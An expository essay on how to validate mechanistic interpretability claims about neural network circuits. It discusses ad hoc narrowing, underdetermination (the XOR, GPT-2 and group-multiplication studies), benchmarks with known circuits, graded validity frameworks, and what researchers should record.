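Philosophers have tried to say when it is objectionable to narrow a scientific claim after it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Karl Popper considered a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. He objected to such hypotheses partly because he thought science should aim for more informative theories, which are easier to refute. A claim that a mechanism covers every prompt except those on which it failed is ad hoc in this sense, because it implies nothing new that could be tested. It is also less informative than the original claim.

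Elie Zahar distinguished three ways a change to a theory can be ad hoc. The change may have no new consequences. It may have new consequences, but none that anyone has verified. Or it may conflict with the guiding ideas of the research programme that produced the theory.

Qwen's circuit for the first item in a list scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about each of the first seven items, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher might respond by excluding from the claim lists of eight where the question is about the eighth item. The narrower claim has no new consequences, so the change is ad hoc in Zahar's first sense.

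The researcher could instead propose that the circuit cannot handle the *last* item in a list. This predicts that the circuit will work for the eighth item in a list of ten, but fail for the tenth, and also fail for the third item in a list of three. A rival proposal is that the circuit cannot handle anything beyond the seventh item, in which case it should fail for the eighth item in the list of ten and work for all three items in the shorter list. Both proposals are ad hoc in Zahar's second sense until someone runs these prompts. The corresponding circuit in Llama scored 0.76 or more on the first seven items and 0.52 on the last, which gives some support to a boundary in this region. But those lists also had eight items, so the scores cannot show whether the boundary depends on the item being last or being eighth.

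The exception would be more credible still if it followed from an account of how the circuit works, which is what Zahar's third sense concerns. In these prompts, a comma follows every item except the last, which is followed by a full stop. Suppose the researcher had already proposed, for independent reasons, that the circuit uses the comma to find the end of each item. Failure on the last item would then follow from the mechanism, as would failure on every item if full stops replaced all the commas.

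A boundary is also better supported if the researcher had little freedom in drawing it. If each of eight positions is recorded as a success or a failure, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of results. A researcher who can list any exceptions can fit all of them, while one who allows only a single cut-off, with successes before it and failures after it, can fit 9. If successes and failures were equally likely and independent, the results would fit some cut-off only 3.5 per cent of the time.

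The prompts that suggested the boundary are now motivating examples for the narrower claim, so testing it requires new prompts from both sides. If the circuit succeeds on new prompts inside the boundary, this supports the claim that it covers them, but does not show that the boundary is in the right place. If it also succeeds outside, the researcher has narrowed the claim too much. Comparing the circuit's answers with the full model's helps explain failures outside the boundary. If the model still answers correctly but the circuit does not, the model is using something that the circuit lacks. If the model also begins to make errors, it may be using the same mechanism on inputs that the mechanism cannot handle. GPT-2 Small's errors when both names occur twice are probably of this kind, because the model still uses the same heads.

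An ad hoc change can later turn out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed to account for energy that seemed to disappear in radioactive decay. Critics could reasonably have called this a superficial rescue of existing theory, but physicists detected the neutrino in 1956. A researcher can likewise propose a new boundary for a claim before testing it, as long as readers know that the original claim was wider and which inputs forced the change. If each new set of prompts forces another exception, the claim will end up covering little more than the examples that suggested it.

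## Different mechanisms that fit the same evidence

A claim about a mechanism can correctly predict the results on every new prompt within its scope and still be false, because a different mechanism may produce the same results. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it fits an incompatible claim equally well. Sometimes a feasible experiment can distinguish the rival claims, as changing the order of the names did for the two rules about an attention head. In other cases, the rival claims predict the same result for every test the researcher's method allows, so only a new kind of test could distinguish them. Hodgkin and Huxley were in this position until biologists could isolate channel proteins.

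Some questions about a mechanism may be answerable even when several mechanisms fit the evidence. McCormick calls a question identified if its answer is the same under every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. Suppose two accounts of how a model does the indirect object task still fit. In both, the model relies on one name being repeated, but the heads that detect the repetition differ. We can then predict that repeating the other name will cause errors, but we cannot say which heads to ablate to prevent them.

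### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consists of a circuit and an interpretation, which assigns a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron in the circuit.

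The researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then, layer by layer, they listed the gates each neuron in each circuit could be computing.

A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron in an invented circuit has the value A + B, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. The neuron computes OR if only 0 counts as "off", and AND if 1 does too. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these. Suppose a second neuron is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the first neuron computed AND, both neurons would be off for (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the output differs between those inputs, so only OR is consistent. In the trained network, this kind of check still left an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or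 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. They tested two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each, they replaced the values of the chosen neurons with values from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

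Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and even one circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms also passed the intervention test, and the same algorithm could pass in more than one place. Fresh examples would not help decide between these explanations, because XOR has only four possible inputs apart from the random noise the researchers added.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement because two circuits that differ by one idle connection count as different explanations. Each criterion was also lenient on its own. A circuit qualified if it computed XOR in isolation, even if the full network didn't rely on it. Ablating each circuit in the full network might have eliminated some. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to meet several criteria. They found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

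When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. But the number fell when they trained a network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks, which suggests they would have more explanations, but they also perform far more tasks, which suggests the opposite. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

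### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that it does not disappear in GPT-2. They looked for circuits that can do a task when every connection outside the circuit carries zero. Their method learns which connections to keep by minimising

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁L(sparsity) + λ₂L(completeness) + λ₃L(overlap)

The fidelity term is high if the circuit does the task badly, and the sparsity term is high if the circuit keeps many connections. The completeness term is high if the rest of the model can still do the task. The overlap term penalises connections that an earlier circuit used. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

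For the indirect object task, the method found two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appeared in either. This overlap was small, but about twice what chance would produce, since two random sets of these sizes from GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections would share about 46. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tests, including several of grammar, they found pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91 per cent and overlaps between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent.

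Accuracy is a loose standard, because a circuit only has to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also used a different search method, Edge Pruning, and found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Some of the variety among circuits therefore seems to come from the loose standard. Chen and colleagues instead think the stricter standard makes circuits keep connections unrelated to the task, and both explanations could be partly right.

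Many circuits can fit the same evidence when more connections contribute to an answer than are needed to produce it. Suppose that ten connections each add 1 to the logit difference, and that a total of 3 is enough for a reliable answer. Any three connections form a sufficient circuit, so there are 120 possible circuits, some of which share no connections. It would be misleading to say that the model uses the three connections in any one circuit, because it uses the other seven just as much. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for models in which the connections' contributions approximately add up.

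They also claim that the alternative circuits are all active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their results do not settle this. Without circuit A, the model did no better than guessing, although 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections were still in place. If B could do the task on its own in the full model, it should have kept doing it. Perhaps B needs the 96 connections it shares with A, or the ablation made the remaining connections interfere with it. Running B alone without the shared connections would test the first possibility.

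Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the same task and found 11 connections that appeared in all of them. These shared connections are evidence for a common core, although Chen and colleagues take their small number as evidence against one. Each circuit contained only about 3 per cent of the model's connections, so random circuits would almost certainly have had no connection common to all 20. The model also gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time using only the 11 shared connections.

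A core of three connections scored 86.7 per cent. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Removing all three from circuits that Chen and colleagues had already found reduced those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. They did find good circuits without the three when they searched separately on each of the two name orders, and they conclude that no connection is indispensable. However, if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, so these circuits may be solving an easier problem.

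Other results suggest that the uniqueness of circuits in language models is a matter of degree. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would normally present as circuits, in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found, across five models, that circuits made of whole components are consistent for a given task but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but not consistent. Some variation may also arise because a model handles different prompts for the same task differently, as Rai and colleagues found.

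### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have disagreed about a mechanism even when they could test a network on every possible input. In one dispute, the networks had a single hidden layer. They took two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and had to identify the permutation that results from doing one after the other, an operation called group multiplication. Five items have 120 permutations, so there were only 14,400 possible inputs.

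Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The same algorithm can add hours on a 12-hour clock, with each hour represented by a rotation of 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, we rotate by 150 degrees and then by 270, which ends at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score of each possible answer is twice the cosine of the angle between it and this position, so 2 o'clock scores 2, while 1 and 3 o'clock score about 1.73. For permutations a and b, the score of a possible answer c is

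score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of a and b.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from their main network. Scores from only two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its outputs. The weights that read the input and produce the output seemed to store these matrices, and the researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden neurons. Ablating the parts the algorithm does not need did not harm performance and often improved it. They concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, although different networks use different sets of matrices.

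In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that many neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset, which here means a set of permutations such as all those that put item 4 first. They proposed that each neuron helps to check one fact about the result.

For example, a neuron might check whether the two permutations together move the fifth item to first place. The permutation that acts first moves the fifth item to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 respectively. The other permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those places it moves to first place. The contributions cancel only when the two places are the same, which means the fifth item ends up first. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final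 places are enough to identify the result without matrix multiplication.

Much of the earlier evidence fit both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would also make the network's outputs correlate with the matrix scores. Ablating unrelated parts should be harmless on either account. They could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

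Stander and colleagues also had evidence that, as far as they could tell, only the coset account explains. A hidden neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so it misses half of the cases in which the contributions fail to cancel. If the coset account is right, making the neurons respond equally to positive and negative inputs should lower the loss. They made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This was a good test because one would usually expect such a change to damage a trained network.

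Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged both accounts partly right but incomplete. Each neuron has both the matrix structure that Chughtai and colleagues described and the coset structure that Stander and colleagues described, but neither group had explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that the network has learned a small set of vectors, which the matrices map to one another. The permutations that send a given vector to another given vector form a coset, which is why both descriptions fit.

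To test an account, they tried to use it to guarantee the network's accuracy. They built an ideal network that works exactly as the account says and calculated how far its correct answer leads the next best one. They then put an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 5 and these differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they can reduce it by 6, the limit doesn't show whether the real network is right.

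Across 100 networks that all had essentially perfect accuracy, proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent, while proofs based on the new account guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average. The guarantee from the new account was nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. Many of the networks in the second group did not work as the new account describes, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half. The guarantee of 0 per cent does not refute the coset account, because translating it into a proof may have produced too low a bound.

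They also ran a null control for Stander and colleagues' interventions by repeating them on a network where the coset account could not be true. The results went in the same direction, so the interventions were weaker evidence for that account than they had seemed.

The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one. Neither size nor the matrix algorithm would have predicted this difference.

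Both descriptions have remained useful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends cosets to approximate cosets and uses them to connect permutations with clock arithmetic. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical account using matrix representations.

### Models with a known circuit

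Nobody knows for certain which circuit a naturally trained model uses, so it is hard to tell how often a false circuit would pass the usual tests. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from short programs and based the other on the indirect object identification task. During training, they replaced the value of a step in the circuit with its value from another input, made the corresponding replacement in the transformer, and penalised the transformer if its output then differed from the circuit's.

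This procedure produced transformers that responded perfectly to interventions on the circuit, but components outside the circuit also affected the answer. Someone who tested only the proposed parts would have wrongly concluded that the circuit alone produced the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they intervened outside the circuit, and after that the outside components had little effect.

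They then ran several automatic search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, identified the true connections significantly better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison that treated circuits found by people as the right answer had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP also did worse than ACDC, but EAP-IG did about as well.

Researchers could also use models like these to measure how strongly passing a test supports a proposed circuit. Suppose the true circuit passes in 80 of the 86 models, and the best false circuit from the same search passes in 43. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 80/43, or about 1.9, so a pass is only weak evidence that a circuit is the true one rather than a false one of that kind. If the false circuit passed in only 4 models, the ratio would be 20.

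We should be careful about applying such a ratio to a natural language model. The InterpBench models are very small, and each performs only one task. Their training also left them with unusually small gradients (the slopes that subnetwork probing and EAP rely on), which may be why those methods did badly. The known circuits may not be completely right either, because outside components had some effect under zero ablation. Most importantly, the training penalises any second mechanism, so we cannot use these models to learn how a method behaves when there are several. Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this kind for assuming that there is a single correct explanation.

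### Whether there must be one correct mechanism

Much research on circuits assumes that each behaviour has one correct mechanistic explanation. One argument for this is that a trained network performs a definite computation on each input. If two explanations differ on whether the network multiplies matrices, they cannot both be right, however well they predict its answers. Méloux and colleagues add that people may need a single explanation to feel that they understand something, though this need would not make any explanation true.

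The opposing view is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point to the dispute about interpretability illusions, where one side defended its method partly on these grounds. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

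The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because the two formulations make the same predictions for every possible experiment, whereas two circuits may give the same results only on the prompts that someone has tried. Controlling a model's behaviour can also depend on which competing explanations are true. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour by ablating a circuit needs to know whether the rest of the model can still produce it.

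The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the example of ten connections, the one true description of what the model does is that it adds up all ten contributions, but 120 small circuits also predict its answers. Presenting any one of these circuits as the complete mechanism would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues likewise regard each circuit they found as meaningful, but as one of many.

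Anyone who claims to have found the one correct mechanism should search for alternatives as hard as they searched for the one they propose, for example by penalising overlap with it. They then need new examples on which the remaining candidates make different predictions. If the evidence already covers every input, as it did for group multiplication, they need newly trained networks or interventions that nobody has tried.

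Someone who asks only for prediction and control still has to demonstrate both on fresh examples. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and two circuits give the same answer on 940 of 1,000 fresh prompts and different answers on the other 60. The 940 prompts don't help us choose between the circuits. On each of the other 60, exactly one circuit agrees with the model. If circuit A agrees on 50 and circuit B on 10, A is the better predictor by 4 percentage points. If each agrees on 30, we can compare them on control by using each circuit to choose an intervention, then testing on further prompts whether it changes the intended behaviour without changing others.

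## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

A researcher who cannot rule out every rival mechanism can still report a finding, as long as the wording matches the evidence. Suppose they have ablated and patched attention heads in GPT-2 Small on 40 prompts from one indirect object template. They could describe the result in three ways that need very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Are tests on the motivating examples enough? |
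|---|---|---|
| "These heads affect the output on these prompts" | Ablating or patching the heads on those prompts changes the output more than doing the same to as many random heads | Yes |
| "This circuit performs the task on this template" | The circuit, once fixed, does the task alone on new sentences drawn at random from the template, and ablating it in the full model damages performance | Only in part |
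| "The model solves the task by this algorithm" | Tests of what each step computes, and correct predictions on new kinds of input where rival algorithms predict something else | No, though they can refute it |

The first claim covers only the 40 prompts, so tests on those prompts can establish it. It doesn't matter if the researcher chose the heads for their large effects, because the claim is only about those effects.

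The second claim covers every sentence the template can produce. The 40 prompts give some support to the choice of heads, but the researcher needs new sentences to test the finished circuit.

The third claim applies beyond the template and rules out other algorithms. Tests on the 40 prompts could not establish it, though they could refute it, for example if ablating the S-inhibition heads left the name movers' attention unchanged.

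Papers often move from the first kind of claim to the third within a few sentences, according to *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework called Mechanistic Validity. Researchers identify some heads in a patching experiment, name them after what they seem to do, and soon write that the model "computes" something with them. Even a name such as "name mover" implies part of a procedure. The framework recommends writing "a circuit faithful to this behaviour under this procedure" instead of "the circuit", unless at least two methods with different assumptions have found it.

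It also lists evidence that could never support certain claims. For example, it treats ablation as a test of whether a component is required, but not of what the component represents. This is right when ablation means replacing a head's output with zero, but too strict for causal scrubbing, which does test what a head represents.

Some researchers go further and infer that a mechanism in a model also operates in whatever the model was trained to predict, such as a brain. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers should use such a mechanism only to form hypotheses, which scientists in the relevant field must then test independently.

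### The five levels of Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five levels. Each level requires everything from the one before it.

| Level | Main additional evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail | A probe that reads grammatical number from activations |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the mechanism changes the behaviour more than ablating a random part of the same size | The original indirect object circuit |
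| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour alone, affects other behaviours much less, and holds up under changes to at least two of the template, ablation method and random seed | The greater-than circuit |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, the mechanism appears in two new sets of prompts or two sizes of model, and at least two of its predictions come true | Induction heads |
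| 5. Validated within scope | Every component has a known function, a new numerical prediction comes true after someone has stated it, and the mechanism fails just outside its scope | Modular addition in a tiny transformer |

Researchers don't have to test new prompts until a late stage. They could reach level 3 on a single template by varying the ablation method and the random seed. Even at level 4, a second model size can replace new sets of prompts. Only level 5 explicitly requires a prediction made before its test, so a "mechanistically supported" claim may not have been tested beyond the template that suggested it.

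Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places the original indirect object circuit at level 2 because nobody had tested whether ablating it leaves other behaviours intact, and because its faithfulness depended on the ablation method. The more detailed case study also lists three untested predictions: whether the circuit is active in related grammatical tasks, whether it emerges at a particular phase of training, and whether other sizes of GPT-2 use the same structure.

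Level 2 seems fair for the claim about the whole circuit, but a single rating doesn't show that the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. For example, Wang and colleagues had good causal evidence about what the S-inhibition heads transmit.

Assigning the levels also involves judgement. *Verdicts* places the greater-than circuit at level 3, but *Case Studies* places it at level 2. They differ in the same way on copy suppression, a proposed mechanism by which an attention head stops the model from repeating a token.

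Two verdicts, "underdetermined" and "disconfirmed", lie outside the scale. Mechanistic Validity gives the docstring circuit as an example of "underdetermined". The circuit might track which variable belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position. Both accounts fit the patching results, and nobody had run the prompts on which their predictions differ.

### An error rate for every step

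Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask for something more exact. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. To compare the two, the researcher needs a function that translates activations into the program's symbols, and another that translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

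1. Starting from the input, the program reaches the same state as the network after each step.
2. Each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous state.
3. Replacing the first few parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the program leaves the answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single part with its corresponding step also leaves the answer unchanged.

If α translates activations into symbols, the first condition is

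Pr[α(network's state after part i) = program's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate. The first and third conditions are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps independently goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, at least one will go wrong on 18 per cent of inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. For example, "(A or B) and (not B or C)" is satisfiable because some choice of true and false for A, B and C makes it true. Each formula given to the network had up to five variables, so it had at most 32 possible choices. According to the proposed explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check whether particular choices satisfy the whole formula.

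The explanation was formed on one set of formulas and tested on another. The account of the first layer identified the clauses correctly in all 80,000 test formulas, so its error rate is below about 0.004 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Palumbo and colleagues had two accounts of the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron activates if any choice from a certain list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which allow a satisfying choice to lower a neuron's activation as well as raise it. At the same confidence level, the simple account was wrong about at least one neuron for up to 30.9 per cent of formulas, compared with 18.2 per cent for the decision trees. But replacing the neurons with the simple account's output changed the network's answer at most 0.3 per cent of the time, while using the decision trees' output changed it up to 1.3 per cent of the time.

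Someone who compared only the answers would therefore have chosen the account that describes the neurons less accurately. Testing the answers on more formulas would not have revealed the mistake.

Palumbo and colleagues also had to set active neurons to an artificially high value to get the low error rates for the answers. Without this adjustment, the error rates were about 13.5 and 24.9 per cent.

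Palumbo and colleagues also tested the account of modular addition that Mechanistic Validity puts at level 5. It matched the network on every test input when they ignored internal differences that had no effect on later steps. When they instead compared internal values rounded to one decimal place, the match for the second step failed completely. An error rate is therefore meaningful only if readers know which differences the researcher ignored.

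### Thresholds fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set a pass mark for four tests before analysing a small transformer that reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested:

- The network's output probabilities diverge from those of the proposed algorithm by less than 0.0001 on average.
- The mean squared difference between the network's weights and those in the specification is below 0.001.
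- The predicted and measured effects of patching each component have a correlation above 0.99.
- The predicted and measured effects of ablating each component also have a correlation above 0.99.

The divergence in the first test was 0.000174, or 1.74 times the limit. McCann reported this as a near miss and did not relax the limit, then traced most of the excess to the output that counts nesting depth. As a check, McCann altered the network so that its output could no longer separate neighbouring depths. The divergence rose almost a thousandfold, so this test can detect a seriously wrong account.

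The network passed the other three tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them. The specification was the trained network itself with labels added, so the weights were bound to match. McCann had planned to predict the effects of patching with a quick approximation, but on five networks the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. The replacement method is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements, apart from small numerical errors.

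Fixing a threshold in advance stops a researcher from lowering it after a failure, but not from changing the measurement, and it doesn't show that the test is severe. McCann got more informative results by using the first network to predict the effects of ablations in four others trained from different random seeds. Three of the four passed the behavioural test, but the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the pass mark.

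In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud formally requires predictions about new models. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data, then tests it on models that weren't used to form the claim.

### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether published papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a result to single out the proposed mechanism. For example, a successful patch supports a claim about one pathway only if the patch did not work through another. That possibility was the concern in the dispute about interpretability illusions.

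Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers from different areas of interpretability research, including the original indirect object paper. A single coder judged whether each paper's abstract made a causal claim, whether the text stated the assumptions behind that claim, whether the paper's researchers tested any of those assumptions, and whether they treated a score such as faithfulness as a substitute for stating them.

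None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption directly, but three partly examined what would follow if one were false. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without explaining how the two were connected, and three did so in part. The other two kept the score and the causal claim separate, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

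Even if the ten papers had been chosen at random, finding no such section in them would be consistent with up to 26 per cent of all papers having one. They weren't, so, as Lin and Liu accept, we can't use them to estimate how common the practice is.

Some of the audit's coding is also questionable. It records no test of assumptions in the indirect object paper, but in that paper Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that, in the worst case, it was far from complete. The audit also lists 10 patched heads, although the circuit contains 26.

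Two people then coded 30 papers using only their abstracts and basic publication details. They found no sections on identification assumptions, but an abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has one. They counted 19 or 26 papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how their disagreements are settled. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

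The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that readers have to work out the assumptions in some influential papers, but not in the whole field. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions in a numbered section, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They also want authors to test each core assumption, vary it, or state what result would count against it. None of these recommendations requires testing the mechanism on new examples.

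### What the proposals require of fresh evidence

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of the two conflicting accounts of group multiplication. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The paper's provisional guidelines include testing explanations on altered inputs and new distributions, using random samples or all of the data, reporting failures, and running the same method on null baselines.

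| Proposal | Fresh evidence required | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | New sets of prompts or a second model size at level 4, and a prediction stated beforehand at level 5 | A claim can reach level 3 on one template |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Test inputs separate from those used to form the explanation | Whether the explanation holds for other kinds of input |
| McCann | None, but the thresholds come before the analysis | Whether the network could have failed the tests |
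| Bugaud | Models that played no part in forming the claim | How to test a large model that nobody can afford to retrain |
| Lin and Liu | None, but authors state their assumptions | Whether the claim holds on any new input |
| Lan and colleagues | Altered inputs and new distributions | How many inputs to use and what counts as a pass |

A separate test set like the one Palumbo and colleagues used is about the right amount of evidence for a claim about one template. A claim about an algorithm also needs tests on the new kinds of input that Lan and colleagues recommend, and researchers should write down their predictions before testing.

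### Objections to strict standards

Researchers exploring an unfamiliar model need freedom to follow hunches, and many good ideas would fail a strict test at first. Lan and colleagues agree that an informal approach served the field well in its early years, and they want only minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A researcher can publish after the second step by presenting the descriptions as hypotheses, and level 1 of Mechanistic Validity requires no causal evidence. This objection to strict standards has more force against reviewers who apply a checklist mechanically. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour.

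Testing also takes time and computing power. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating methods on five dimensions, including stability and how well people understand the results, but concede that this may take too many resources for large studies and that the pass marks may be arbitrary. However, testing a finished circuit usually takes much less time and computing power than finding it. A search that ablates each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections on 100 prompts needs about 3.2 million runs, while comparing the resulting circuit with the full model on 300 fresh prompts needs 600.

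Software can also reduce the labour. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs six checks on a circuit with one command.

Some tests still take a lot of computing. Repeating a whole search on 20 randomised networks takes about 20 times as much as the original search. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the number of tests needed to certify that a circuit meets a threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance between its true score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a circuit with a true score of 0.82 therefore needs about 25 times as many tests as one with a true score of 0.90. When that is too many, the researcher can report the estimated score and its margin of error without claiming that the circuit passes.

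A single well-studied case can also be enough to prove that a mechanism exists, as Lindsey and colleagues argued about their attribution graphs. Finding one circuit that does a task proves that a circuit of that size can do it, but not that every smaller circuit would fail. In a model with 12 heads, showing that no circuit of one, two or three heads is sufficient means ruling out 12 + 66 + 220 = 298 circuits. A single case also doesn't show how often the model uses the mechanism or whether the researcher has described its steps correctly.

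An intervention can be useful even if nobody has confirmed how it works. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly by success in practical tasks such as controlling its behaviour. Mechanistic Validity discusses ROME, a method that changes facts a model has learned by editing its MLP weights, and finds that the edits have strong effects although the evidence that those layers store the facts is weak.

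Someone who only wants to edit facts can ignore the claim about storage, but they still need fresh examples to show that the edits work. Lee and colleagues describe a feature associated with refusing requests. Researchers identified it from chat conversations, and it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Lan and colleagues reply to the objection similarly, arguing that researchers must define what it means for an intervention to work and test it on data that resemble its actual use.

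### What to record

Readers can judge most mechanism claims for themselves if the researcher keeps a short record. For the claim that an attention head attends to the name that occurs once, it might contain the following:

- The examples that suggested the claim were 40 prompts, all in the order Mary, John, John.
- The researcher examined 144 heads, considered 3 attention patterns for each, and abandoned two earlier accounts.
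- Before testing, the researcher chose the head, the rule, the way of measuring attention and 60 new prompts in the order John, Mary, John.
- The claim would fail if the head attended to the repeated name on more than 10 of the 60 prompts.
- The claim applies to one trained copy of GPT-2 Small and to sentences with two people.

The limit of 10 makes this a severe test. A head that follows the rule 90 per cent of the time would exceed the limit in only about 3 per cent of tests, whereas a head that chose between the names at random would almost certainly exceed it. If the researcher lost count of the patterns they tried, they should note this in the record.

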